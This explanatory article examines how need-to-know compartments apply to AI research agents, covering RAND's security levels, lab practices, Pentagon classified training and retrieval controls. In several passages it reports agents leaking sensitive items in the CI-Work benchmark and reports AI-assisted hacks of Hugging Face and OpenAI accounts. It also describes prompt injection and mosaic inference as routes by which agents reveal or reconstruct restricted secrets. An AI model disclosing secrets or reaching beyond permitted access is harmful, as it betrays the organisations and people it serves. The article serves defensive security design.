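# Applying need-to-know compartments to AI research agents

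## Need-to-know, compartments and research agents

Need-to-know is an information security rule that lets a person see a secret only if their current task requires it. Governments apply it to classified information, and some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to their own research. The rule was developed for people, who read a limited amount, work on a few projects at a time and forget much of what they see. AI companies now also give research work to agents, which are programs built on large language models that can read code, run experiments and write up the results. Copies of one model may work on every project in a company at once. Anyone guarding research secrets therefore has to work out how much of need-to-know still applies when the researcher is one of many copies of the same model.

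### What a laboratory wants to protect

A research secret is a non-public technique, result or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems. It can be as small as a trick that keeps a training run stable, or as large as a whole recipe, meaning the full combination of techniques and settings needed to reproduce a result. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insight" for much the same thing. Its definition covers new model designs, training methods, ways of cleaning data, methods that improve a model after its first training, and methods that make a finished model run faster or answer better. It excludes the finished model itself, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

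Such secrets are worth stealing because they multiply what a thief can do with the computing power he already has. According to figures used by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain each year. A thief who takes a training technique, rather than a finished model to run, can improve every model he trains afterwards, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

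These techniques are also hard to guard. A company can keep a finished model, which is a very large file, on a few protected servers, but a technique is spread across code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who use it. Some of the most valuable techniques are also among the smallest. Participants in the RAND study said the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the kind of idea that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that a laboratory may not be able to rely on guarding a few of its most valuable secrets, and they make compartments the central principle of their framework.

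### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A clearance is an organisation's standing judgement that it can trust someone with secrets of a given sensitivity. Under need-to-know, even a cleared person sees a secret only if their present task requires it.

Suppose two researchers at a laboratory have passed the same background checks and hold clearance for its most sensitive projects. One adjusts the settings of the training run, and the other chooses which books and web pages go into the training data. The second researcher is as trustworthy as the first, but she has no access to the training settings because she can do her job without them. If her manager moves her to the training team, she gains that access and, under a strict reading of need-to-know, loses her access to the data team's secrets on the same day.

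The second test exists because even a trusted researcher can leak secrets, and she cannot leak what she never saw. A loyal researcher can lose a laptop, type her password into a false login page or talk too freely at a conference. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that attackers at every skill level, including amateurs, could exploit exposed passwords, social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker) and leaks through former employees.

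A compartment makes this a standing arrangement. It is a named set of secrets with its own list of authorised holders and its own handling rules, so staff do not have to argue each request from scratch. A recent agreement at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly limits what trusted visitors can see. In autumn 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company announced that it would give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. It told its own employees to share information with them, but withheld certain categories that it considered especially likely to leak, including model architectures.

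Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give compartments two purposes. The first is to limit the "blast radius" of a compromise, so that an attacker who breaks into one compartment gets only that compartment's secrets. The second is to reduce the number of people who have complete knowledge of the organisation's most sensitive techniques.

A company can achieve one of these purposes without the other. It might restrict access to each project separately but give a dozen senior staff access to all of them. A break-in at one project would then do limited damage, but any of the twelve could take the secrets of every project to a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide where the boundaries should run. As examples, they suggest separating new model designs from data-processing techniques, research prototypes from production systems, and general advances from those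 specific to dangerous capabilities.

### Five levels of separation

The RAND framework has five insight security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a laboratory at level 4 also meets the requirements of levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | How the laboratory separates its research secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | No compartments |
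| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Formal compartments with technical enforcement |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with state support, one year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with state support, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers |

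At level 1, the laboratory has ordinary good security, including encrypted messages and multi-factor authentication, but anyone who gets past the login can read any team's work. Level 2 relies on managers to share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and no software stops them from sharing it more widely.

Level 3 is the first level at which compartments are formally documented and enforced by computer systems. The laboratory records which compartments it has and who belongs to each. It gives each compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about the contents, and members sign a non-disclosure agreement that names the codeword. The login system automatically refuses access to everyone else, and a monitoring system records attempts to cross a compartment boundary. Files carry labels that name the compartments their data came from. Anything derived from that data should inherit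 the labels; otherwise a researcher could remove the restriction by copying three paragraphs into a new document.

At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who obtains the keys to one cannot use them to decrypt data in another. The operating system now tracks the labels. When a program opens a sensitive file, the system marks every copy, export and intermediate file that results, and it blocks attempts to write them to an unapproved destination unless someone has logged an exemption. The laboratory also uses fewer databases and file stores that several compartments share, since each could let data pass between compartments.

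Level 5 applies the separation to buildings and people. Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, and moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Data moves between compartments on physical media, with two people present. Compartments buy their equipment from different suppliers, so that one tampered shipment cannot compromise them all.

This scheme rests on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, ten in person and ten who sent contributions separately. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for documented cases. For each attack, participants marked whether a given class of attacker could carry it out and whether a defence would hold. The researchers combined these answers into five-point scores and compared the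 attack and defence scores to look for levels that were too weak or needlessly strict. Most participants came from security work; the study's breakdown of expertise lists four people in security engineering, four in security leadership and one in AI research.

Workshop participants strongly agreed that research secrets need compartments of some sophistication. They disagreed about expensive measures such as shielded rooms, which most people from the intelligence world considered essential and some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted. They also disagreed about whether the added protection justifies the lost productivity. The ratings are informed opinions about which measures would stop which attackers, not measurements of how any compartment scheme performed in a working laboratory. The workshop also took place more than a year before RAND published the study in July 2026, which is a long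 time in this field.

### ALPINE and SUMMIT

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request at a fictional company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has developed a recipe that reaches a given level of capability with far less computation than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate team that curates training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the make-up of the data so that she can decide which data to prioritise next. Her question is legitimate and quite narrow, and she does not need the recipe itself.

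With almost no security in place, she asks a colleague over Slack, a workplace chat service, and he pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. She saves it to her laptop. Something similar may have happened in real life. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, an Indian Express article that carries Reuters reporting. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.

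At level 1, Dr. Chen's messages go through a managed, logged system, and she opens the training team's repository (its store of code and documents) with her ordinary login. She still receives the full recipe, and anyone who stole any employee's password could get it too.

The first real change comes at Level 2, where she can't access the repository. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. Nothing would have stopped him from sending the whole document if he had been in a hurry.

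At level 3 the two teams' compartments get codewords, ALPINE for the training recipe and SUMMIT for data curation. At this level Dr. Chen never sees an ALPINE document. Instead, the owner of the ALPINE compartment authorises a mediated transfer, in which a reviewed and logged summary passes between compartments in place of the original. A researcher with ALPINE access writes the summary, which describes how efficiency changes with the composition of the data but omits the techniques and settings. It goes through a dedicated channel and carries a label recording its source. The monitoring system raises an alert because no one has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An attacker who takes over everything in SUMMIT gets only the summary of the ALPINE material, and an insider who asks one compartment after another for material leaves a pattern that security staff can see.

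Level 4 also requires approval from two ALPINE staff and puts a unique marker in Dr. Chen's copy, so the company can trace a leaked copy to her. Any document she writes from the summary has the same restrictions as the summary.

By level 5 she does not know who works in ALPINE, and ALPINE staff may not discuss their work outside their own secure building. Her request goes through administrators who can see that it exists but cannot see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on removable media to a designated handover point. She receives much the same kind of summary as at level 3. The extra precautions protect ALPINE against an attacker with the resources of a state, who would now have to recruit someone or break in at each compartment separately.

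All of this depends on the summary. Someone who understands the recipe has to judge what Dr. Chen can learn from it, and the scenario assumes this person judges well.

### Compartments in practice at OpenAI and METR

OpenAI has used a comparable system called "information tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (July 2025) says that a project goes into a "tent", and only people "read into" that project may see its code and data or discuss it. The tent around o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was codenamed Strawberry. Only employees with specific permission could discuss it with the people working on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the rule covered talk in shared office space, where everyone else had to keep quiet or take the conversation elsewhere.

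Staff found this hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person complained. The early tents seem to have lacked the mediated transfer in the RAND scenario, so someone in Dr. Chen's position could either join the project and see all of it or stay outside and learn nothing. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun to give more people access to only the things they needed, which is closer to need-to-know. All three outlets were relaying one Financial Times article, which relied on unnamed people close to the company, so their reports are not independent confirmations.

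Later reporting suggests that OpenAI's tents did not fully restrict access to sensitive projects. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that it kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The repository's size and disorder once gave some protection because an intruder would have struggled to find anything in it, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain critical details of its models.

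Both accounts can be true. A company can tightly restrict access to a few projects and leave the rest widely accessible to its staff. A breach reported by the security firm Hacktron AI illustrates the blast radius problem. The firm said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached internal systems that included the shared repository.

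More detail is public about METR's arrangements, because METR described them itself in February 2026. AI developers sometimes give METR access to unannounced models, so most of the secrets it keeps belong to others. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and prefixes documents and chat channels with their level so that nobody has to remember it. An unannounced model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they say "the playful-panda lab" instead of the developer's name.

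Technical limits accompany the codenames. Only the researchers on a given evaluation can send requests to the model or see what it writes. METR's agents are public and its core team shares the code that analyses results, but for each evaluation staff make a secret copy of these repositories that only the people on that evaluation can open. This keeps the general method available to colleagues while restricting access to the details that would identify the client.

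METR also trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive words in calendar entries, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. It also includes telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a certain model, because people can work out from enough of these denials which model it does have.

METR's use of codenames and enforced access lists resembles RAND's level 3, although METR's post is its own high-level account and gives no figures on how often the rules fail. The laboratories may soon want stricter rules for outside evaluators who work on their premises. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion include a ban on working at one laboratory while embedded at another. RAND has the same rule at level 5 for staff in the most sensitive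 compartments.

### Research agents

In all these arrangements, people hold the secrets. A research agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out research tasks over many steps. The model produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or starting a training run. The software then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. For example, an agent in SUMMIT might be asked which of four sources of text the company should buy more of. It could write a script, train a small model on each source, compare their scores and draft a recommendation.

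An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run as many instances as its computers can handle, each on a different task. By default, an instance has no access to what the others are doing, but a shared folder or message board is enough to connect them. The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026 to hack Hugging Face, another AI company.

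Each instance has its own context, the text and data it works from: its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its commands and its own notes. The context disappears when the instance ends, unless the software saves some of it.

Much of an agent's context comes from retrieval, in which software searches a document store and adds what it finds to the context. If Dr. Chen asks an agent about data quality, the software may search thousands of internal documents and give the agent the ten that match best. She may never learn which ten. If the search covers documents she isn't allowed to read, the answer can contain material from someone else's compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise this risk about internal AI tools in general.

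An agent also has knowledge that no one placed in its context. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learned in training. Every instance of a model uses the same weights, so whatever a company has trained into them is present on every project. No single weight or block of weights corresponds to a particular document in the way that a file does.

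Companies usually make specialised models from a general one, called the base model, rather than training each from scratch. They can continue training the base model and change all its weights, which produces a second complete model. Another method, which takes less computation, is to leave the base model's weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can attach to the base model or remove.

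Low-rank adaptation, a common kind of adapter, works on the matrices, or large tables of numbers, that make up a model. Suppose a matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Engineers leave *W* unchanged and train two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then calculates with *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. A laboratory could train one adapter on ALPINE's documents and another on SUMMIT's and store each under its own access list. With neither attached, the base model is unchanged.

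## Why the rule does not carry over unchanged from people to agents

The need-to-know rule depends on facts about people that nobody had to write down. A researcher is an expert in only a few areas. She keeps what she learns in her own memory, which her colleagues do not share and her employer cannot erase. She passes it on slowly, by talking and writing, and if she passes it to the wrong person she can lose her job or end up in court. None of this is quite true of a research agent. Some of the differences weaken the rule, and others make it easier to enforce.

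### What the rule assumes about people

A laboratory gets some unplanned protection from its staff's limited expertise. Someone in the finance department who comes across a page of ALPINE's training settings probably can't tell which numbers matter. Even Dr. Chen, who works on data, might overlook an unusual one. An agent built on a broadly capable model could pick out the unusual setting and, if it has the computing power, start testing it the same afternoon. The disorder of OpenAI's shared repository gave similar accidental protection, which agents weakened for the same reason. Loose access rules that were barely adequate for people are therefore riskier when agents can open the same files.

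People also have separate memories. When Dr. Chen reads a document, nobody else learns what is in it, so the company can keep a list of who knows. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published an internal policy under which every secret project has a document naming each person who knows about it. A list like this works for agents only to the extent that instances have separate knowledge. If a company trains a model on ALPINE's documents, every instance of that model belongs on the ALPINE list, even those doing unrelated work such as booking meeting rooms.

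People cannot unlearn a secret on request. Under Conjecture's policy, people who leave a secret project stay on record, in a separate list, as knowing about it. Agents have an advantage here because an instance's context can be deleted when its task ends. A laboratory could have one instance read the ALPINE recipe, write the summary for Dr. Chen and then shut down, so that no new person or agent would retain the recipe. The laboratory would also have to delete everything the instance saved, such as notes, logs and temporary copies. None of this deletion affects the model's weights.

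Agents can also spread secrets faster than people. A researcher who describes a recipe over lunch will probably get some of it wrong, while an instance can copy the whole document exactly into a folder that a thousand other instances read within minutes, long before a security officer looks at the alert. But agents normally communicate through software that the laboratory runs, so the laboratory can record, filter or block their messages. It can't do this with people talking in a corridor, and Conjecture asks its staff to share secrets by word of mouth and keep them out of writing where possible. A full record of agents' messages will also contain the secrets, so it needs the same restrictions as the compartment it came from.

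Contracts and law are the safeguards that work least well on agents. Conjecture has its staff sign non-disclosure agreements and dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders. It also relies on the damage a leak would do to the leaker's reputation in a small field. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, says that an AI used in classified work "can't be 'cleared' like a person", so users have to trust the system around it instead. The people who instruct agents still have contracts, and a laboratory can still punish an employee who sends an agent to fetch something the employee shouldn't see.

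A laboratory can partly replace deterrence with testing. METR questions each new employee in mock interviews, but a laboratory could try thousands of times to trick a model into revealing a planted secret before giving it access to a real one. The results would be some evidence about every instance with the same weights. Agents also avoid some human mistakes, such as talking too freely at a conference, but they read web pages and files in which an attacker can hide instructions (prompt injection).

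### Weights, context and outside stores

For a person, "Does she know the secret?" usually has a single answer. For an agent it depends on where the secret is.

| Place | Which instances can use it | How the laboratory can remove a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every instance of the model, on every project | Retrain the model or return to an earlier version |
| Context | One instance, during one task | End the instance and delete anything it saved |
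| Outside stores, such as documents, code and saved notes | Any instance with access to the store | Delete the file or withdraw access |

Suppose Dr. Chen asks an agent in SUMMIT how the efficiency of the training recipe depends on the data. If the recipe is in ALPINE's document store, the laboratory can deny the agent access to the file, much as it does with her. The search software needs to apply the same rule, or the recipe could appear in the answer she receives. That would be a serious leak, but it would involve one instance, and the laboratory could trace it in the search logs.

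If a restricted recipe is in the model's weights, the agent can use it without requesting a file. The access system then has no request to refuse, and the logs record only a question and an answer. To enforce the compartment, the laboratory would need a reliable way to stop the model from using part of what it has learned.

This distinction limits what some familiar safeguards can do. AFCEA describes systems in which the model must find a classified document and cite it before answering, and may not answer from memory. That is a sensible way to reduce invented answers, but it doesn't remove anything from the weights, so it keeps secrets safe only if nobody has trained the model on them.

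Protecting a model's weights from theft also doesn't control what users can learn from the model. The RAND framework lets an organisation choose separate security levels for its weights and its research secrets. A company might guard its weights very strictly and still let thousands of employees query the model. If the company has trained its secrets into that model, any of those employees could ask it about ALPINE.

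The weights still need protection because someone who steals them may be able to extract what the model learned. Breaking Defense's *How to tame your chatbot* (2024) made this point about the US military, which has to protect algorithms trained on its data as well as the data itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, even if the training data didn't describe those techniques. An instance can't ordinarily inspect its own weights. But if its tools can open the folder where the company keeps its models, those files are one more outside store, and the laboratory should restrict access to them.

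### The argument that no agent is outside a compartment

There is a simple argument that compartments are pointless for agents:

1. All of a laboratory's agents run on one broadly capable model.
2. A broadly capable model either holds every research secret or can work it out.
3. An agent that holds a secret, or can work it out, is not outside that secret's compartment.
4. Therefore no agent is outside any compartment.

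The first premise is a fair description of a laboratory that uses its best model for everything, although the laboratory could use different models for different projects. The third is reasonable if "work it out" means working it out quickly and with few resources. The second is mistaken because skill is not the same as knowledge of particular facts.

Suppose the laboratory hires the most gifted AI researcher in the world, who has read every published paper in the field. On her first morning she still doesn't know the ALPINE recipe: which published techniques the team adopted, what settings it chose, and which promising ideas failed when the team tried them on a large model. However clever she is, she can't deduce these facts, because they are about what happened in one laboratory. Her talent and reading don't put her inside ALPINE, and the same is true of an agent whose model has read the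 same papers.

She can guess. As a simplified example, suppose the recipe consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. If she gets each choice right nine times out of ten, independently of the others, her chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. On average she makes two mistakes, and she doesn't know where they are. A recipe with two mistakes might still be useful, so her skill is worth a lot to a competitor. But she would need experiments to find and correct the mistakes.

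Much of a secret can lie in a particular fact, such as which technique a company chose. Conjecture's policy restricts new techniques for training networks faster. It also restricts the news that the company has used a published technique, because that would draw attention to the idea. A model trained on the literature already has a description of the published technique, but not the fact that Conjecture chose it.

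Still, the second premise is sometimes true, most clearly when a laboratory trains its general model on its own code, documents and chat messages, or on records of what earlier agents did. An agent that has learned the company's code should be more useful to people who work on it. The model may not be able to repeat all of this material, but after such training the laboratory can no longer assume that an instance in SUMMIT lacks ALPINE's secrets.

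A capable model may be able to guess a very simple secret without being told it. If the model suggests ten ways to make training cheaper and one of them is ALPINE's main idea, the only thing left to protect is the fact that this one works. The model might then identify it by combining a few facts it is permitted to see, which is known as mosaic inference.

An agent can also close the gap by running experiments. In the example above, if the choices don't affect each other, it can test them one at a time in about 20 comparisons instead of trying a million combinations. Small tests may take little compute, though their results may not hold in a large training run. An agent with no computing budget is therefore less able to work out ALPINE's secrets than the same agent with a thousand chips. As models improve at research, they will need fewer tests, and some secrets will lose their value sooner.

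The argument from generality is therefore strong against a laboratory that trains one model on everything, but much weaker against one that keeps its secrets out of the training data and gives them to an instance only when a task requires them. The second laboratory can use a single model on every project and still have compartments, although its simplest secrets may not stay secret for long.

### Many holders of one secret

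Organisations also limit the number of people who know a secret because each additional person could leak it. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all of them keep it is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Conjecture works this out for 30 people. If each is 99 per cent reliable, the probability that the secret is kept is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.74. At 95 per cent each it falls to 0.21, and at 90 per cent to 0.04. These reliabilities are illustrative, but they show why even a company of trustworthy people shouldn't share every secret with all its staff.

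Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the failures are independent. For people, independence is a rough approximation. The same false login page might fool several of them, but they have different habits, friends and worries, and an attacker usually has to work on each one separately. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a prompt that tricks one copy into revealing a secret is likely to work on others. An attacker who can use the model anywhere can also practise on another copy first, which is impossible with a person.

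Suppose two laboratories each have 30 compartments with one secret in each. In the first, a different person holds each secret. In the second, 30 copies of one model hold them, and an attacker can reach all 30. Each person or copy has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, but the copies have exactly the same weakness, so they all leak or none do.

| Outcome | Thirty people, independent | Thirty copies, one shared weakness |
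|---|---|---|
| No secret leaks | 74% | 99% |
| Exactly one leaks | 22% | 0% |
| Two or more leak | 4% | 1%, and all thirty leak |

Both laboratories lose 0.3 secrets on average. The laboratory with copies is more likely to lose nothing, but when it loses something, it loses all 30 secrets at once, and compartments exist largely to prevent that. The chance that 30 independent people all leak is 0.01<sup>30</sup>, which is effectively zero.

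Real agents fall somewhere between these columns. Each instance has a different context, and most models choose their words partly at random, so a trick that works on one instance can fail on the next. These differences bring back some of the original problem. If a thousand instances hold the same secret and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it by accident, the probability that none does is about 0.37. A laboratory with many agents has to worry about many small accidents as well as one weakness shared by all of them.

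The laboratory can give the secret to fewer instances and let each hold it for an hour instead of the length of a human career. Conjecture points out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. The laboratory can also put each compartment's agents behind a separate login and network, so that an attacker with a working trick still has to deliver it 30 times. These barriers make failures more independent even though the model is the same. Asking the model to be careful doesn't make them more independent, because every copy would tend to miss the same risks.

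### The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data

The US military has had to consider these problems with its own secrets. Early in 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that models on classified networks could already read such data to answer questions, but did not learn from it. The proposed training would build material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models.

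According to The Decoder, the training would use a copy of the company's model in data centres approved for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials first wanted to test the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that a model trained on classified records could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations similar to past events that the public never heard about.

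These precautions deal mainly with outsiders. Engadget summarises a different risk raised by Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. The secrets would be unlikely to reach the public, because the military would have its own versions of the models. But if the whole department used the same version, staff could receive information they weren't cleared to see, without anyone breaking in.

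*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. An analyst who works on Iraq has no need to read reports from secret sources about Chinese military technology. But if her AI assistant has learned everything the agency knows, she could ask it for the real names of human agents in Asia. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond says. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the choice a Catch-22 because giving an assistant enough information to do its job means giving it too much.

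Raymond proposes keeping the secrets out of the model. The Iraq analyst gets an assistant connected to a library that contains only documents for her work. It finds the relevant reports and passes them to a commercial model on secure servers, which uses them to write an answer. The system can delete the question and the answer at the end of the session. If she asks about China, the assistant finds nothing in the library. Raymond runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for such libraries, so he has a commercial interest in this solution. But it does make sense, because the secrets are kept in a store with an access list and enter only one context for a short time.

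This approach works only if the model has not learned the restricted material in training. German notes that the commercial model in the example has no classified information about China in its training data. If the Pentagon trained the shared model on classified reports from every region, the analyst's restricted library would still control what the assistant could look up, but the assistant might answer from what it learned in training. The Pentagon could avoid this by training a separate version for each group of cleared users, which would multiply the number of models, or by training only on material that every user may see, which would leave out much of the material that makes the plan attractive.

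An earlier system shows that letting a model read files without learning from them is practical but not a complete answer. *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis* (ClearanceJobs, 2024) described a model, cut off from the internet, that could read files but not learn from them in a way that changed its output. Cutting a system off from the internet does not separate the people who share it, and the article reported a concern that data could still spill between protected intelligence projects.

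There appears to have been no public announcement since then that training on classified data has begun, but the use of models on classified networks has grown quickly. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on networks for secret and more restricted data, according to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that the department had released almost no details of the contracts. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how the department separates one group's data from another's.

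The Pentagon has also moved away from relying on one model. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He wanted several models partly because any single one might fall behind its competitors. Using several could also mean that a trick which works on one fails on another. Having several models wouldn't create compartments, though, if every analyst could use every model and all the models had learned the same secrets.

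Meanwhile, the department is under pressure to share more. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, in a 5 October memorandum about using AI to classify documents, complained that outdated procedures trap vital data in "stovepipes". Later that month Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, the study's subjects include how suppliers would get access to customers' data on those networks, and whether one security approval could cover services that several military departments and intelligence organisations use at the same time.

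## Limiting what an agent can read, retrieve and remember

A laboratory that keeps its secrets out of a model's weights still has to put some of them into an agent's context for the agent to do much research. The laboratory therefore has to control which documents each instance receives. It also has to control where each instance's writing goes, because an agent that has read a secret can repeat it in notes, code and messages that have no obvious connection to the original file.

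### Permission-aware retrieval

Suppose Dr. Chen asks an agent in SUMMIT how much computer code the next training run should include. Ordinary retrieval could bring ALPINE's documents into the agent's context, whereas permission-aware retrieval returns only documents the agent may read for this request.

When a document enters the store, software labels it with the names of its compartments, cuts it into passages of a few paragraphs and copies the label to each passage. It then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the vectors and their labels in an index. The vectors let a search for "share of code" find a passage about "the proportion of programming data".

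When Dr. Chen asks a question, the software works out which compartments the agent may read, based on whose permissions it carries. It searches the index, selects the best passages and checks each one against the current access list, because someone may have lost access since the index was built. It then adds the passages that pass to the context, with their labels.

The software can apply the access rule before the search or after it. If it filters afterwards, it ranks all the company's passages and then removes the forbidden ones. Suppose SUMMIT's agents may read 5 per cent of the passages, and good matches are equally common in every compartment. On average, the filter would leave only 0.5 of the top ten passages, so the software would have to fetch about 200 to end up with ten. Filtering afterwards can also leak information. If an agent asks for ten passages and gets two, it can infer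 that eight restricted ones matched its question. By asking about synthetic data in fifty different ways and counting the missing passages each time, it could learn a good deal about ALPINE without reading any of its documents.

If the software filters first, it searches only the permitted passages, so the restricted ones affect neither the results nor their number. This is the safer default, but it can be slower, because many vector indexes rely on shortcuts that work less well when most entries are off limits. A laboratory can avoid the slowdown by building a separate index for each compartment. The Iraq analyst's library that German described works roughly this way.

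OpenAI says its in-house data agent, which answers employees' questions about the company's data, can query only the tables that the employee who is asking could already open. This prevents the agent from giving people new access, but it isn't quite need-to-know, because an employee may have access to forty tables when her question requires three. A stricter system would give the agent permission for only those three and withdraw it when the task ended.

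### Copies that need labels too

A label protects a document only if every program that handles the document checks the label. Early in 2026, Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarised emails in users' drafts and sent-items folders despite confidentiality labels that should have prevented it. Microsoft blamed a coding error and said that nobody had gained access to information they couldn't already see, so the failure was fairly mild.

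Retrieval systems also make copies of what they handle. One is the index, and anyone who can search ALPINE's index can learn which topics ALPINE works on. Another is a cache of answers to common questions. If an ALPINE researcher asks how efficiency depends on the data and the system stores the answer, Dr. Chen could ask the same question and get ALPINE's answer without a search. The stored answer therefore needs the labels of all the passages used to produce it. Logs and project folder summaries prepared in advance also need the labels of their sources. Some copies may also be outside the laboratory's control. German warns that documents given to a commercial model can end up in a temporary cache that the provider may be able to see.

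Long-term memory is probably the easiest place to overlook. Many agents save notes for later instances, such as "the training team's method works badly when code is more than 30 per cent of the data". This note contains no codeword or file name, so an instance that retrieves it three months later can't tell that it came from ALPINE unless the software saved a label with it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called GAAP that keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks.

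The operating-system tracking at RAND's level 4 needs some changes for agents, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed their levels mainly around human staff. An agent usually sends its context over a network to a server that runs the model, and the same server may answer requests from every compartment. If the operating system treated the server as one program, everything the server produced would soon have every label in the company. If it ignored the server, the answers would have no labels. The software that runs the agents therefore has to track the labels itself for each request.

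### Relying on the agent's discretion

The laboratory could avoid much of this work if telling an agent not to pass on anything sensitive were enough. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents judge what is too sensitive to pass on, using 125 simulated office tasks. The tasks covered messages to superiors, to junior staff, between peers, across the organisation and to outsiders.

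In each task the agent searched simulated emails, chats and meeting records, then wrote to a recipient. It normally had access to four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't see. No attacker was involved. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) gives the example of an agent negotiating a software renewal. The agent told the vendor how much the company used the software, which was fine, but also revealed the company's negotiating tactics, contingency budget and planned acquisition.

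Fu and colleagues tested nine models. The share of tasks in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok-3, the source of LeadDev's figure of 51 per cent. A single disclosure was enough for a task to count. Grok-3 disclosed 26.7 per cent of the sensitive items, the highest proportion in the study. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also passed on only 53 per cent of the information that recipients needed.

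Instructions to be discreet helped a little. GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in 27.8 per cent of tasks without any such instruction and in 21.3 per cent when told to withhold sensitive information, but the share of necessary information it passed on also fell, from 93 to 81 per cent. When prompted to consider the roles of sender and recipient, it disclosed something sensitive in 22.1 per cent of tasks and passed on 85 per cent of the necessary information. The disclosure rate nearly doubled when users listed relevant sources for the agent without checking them for sensitive material. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to the small models missing the sensitive details in long documents.

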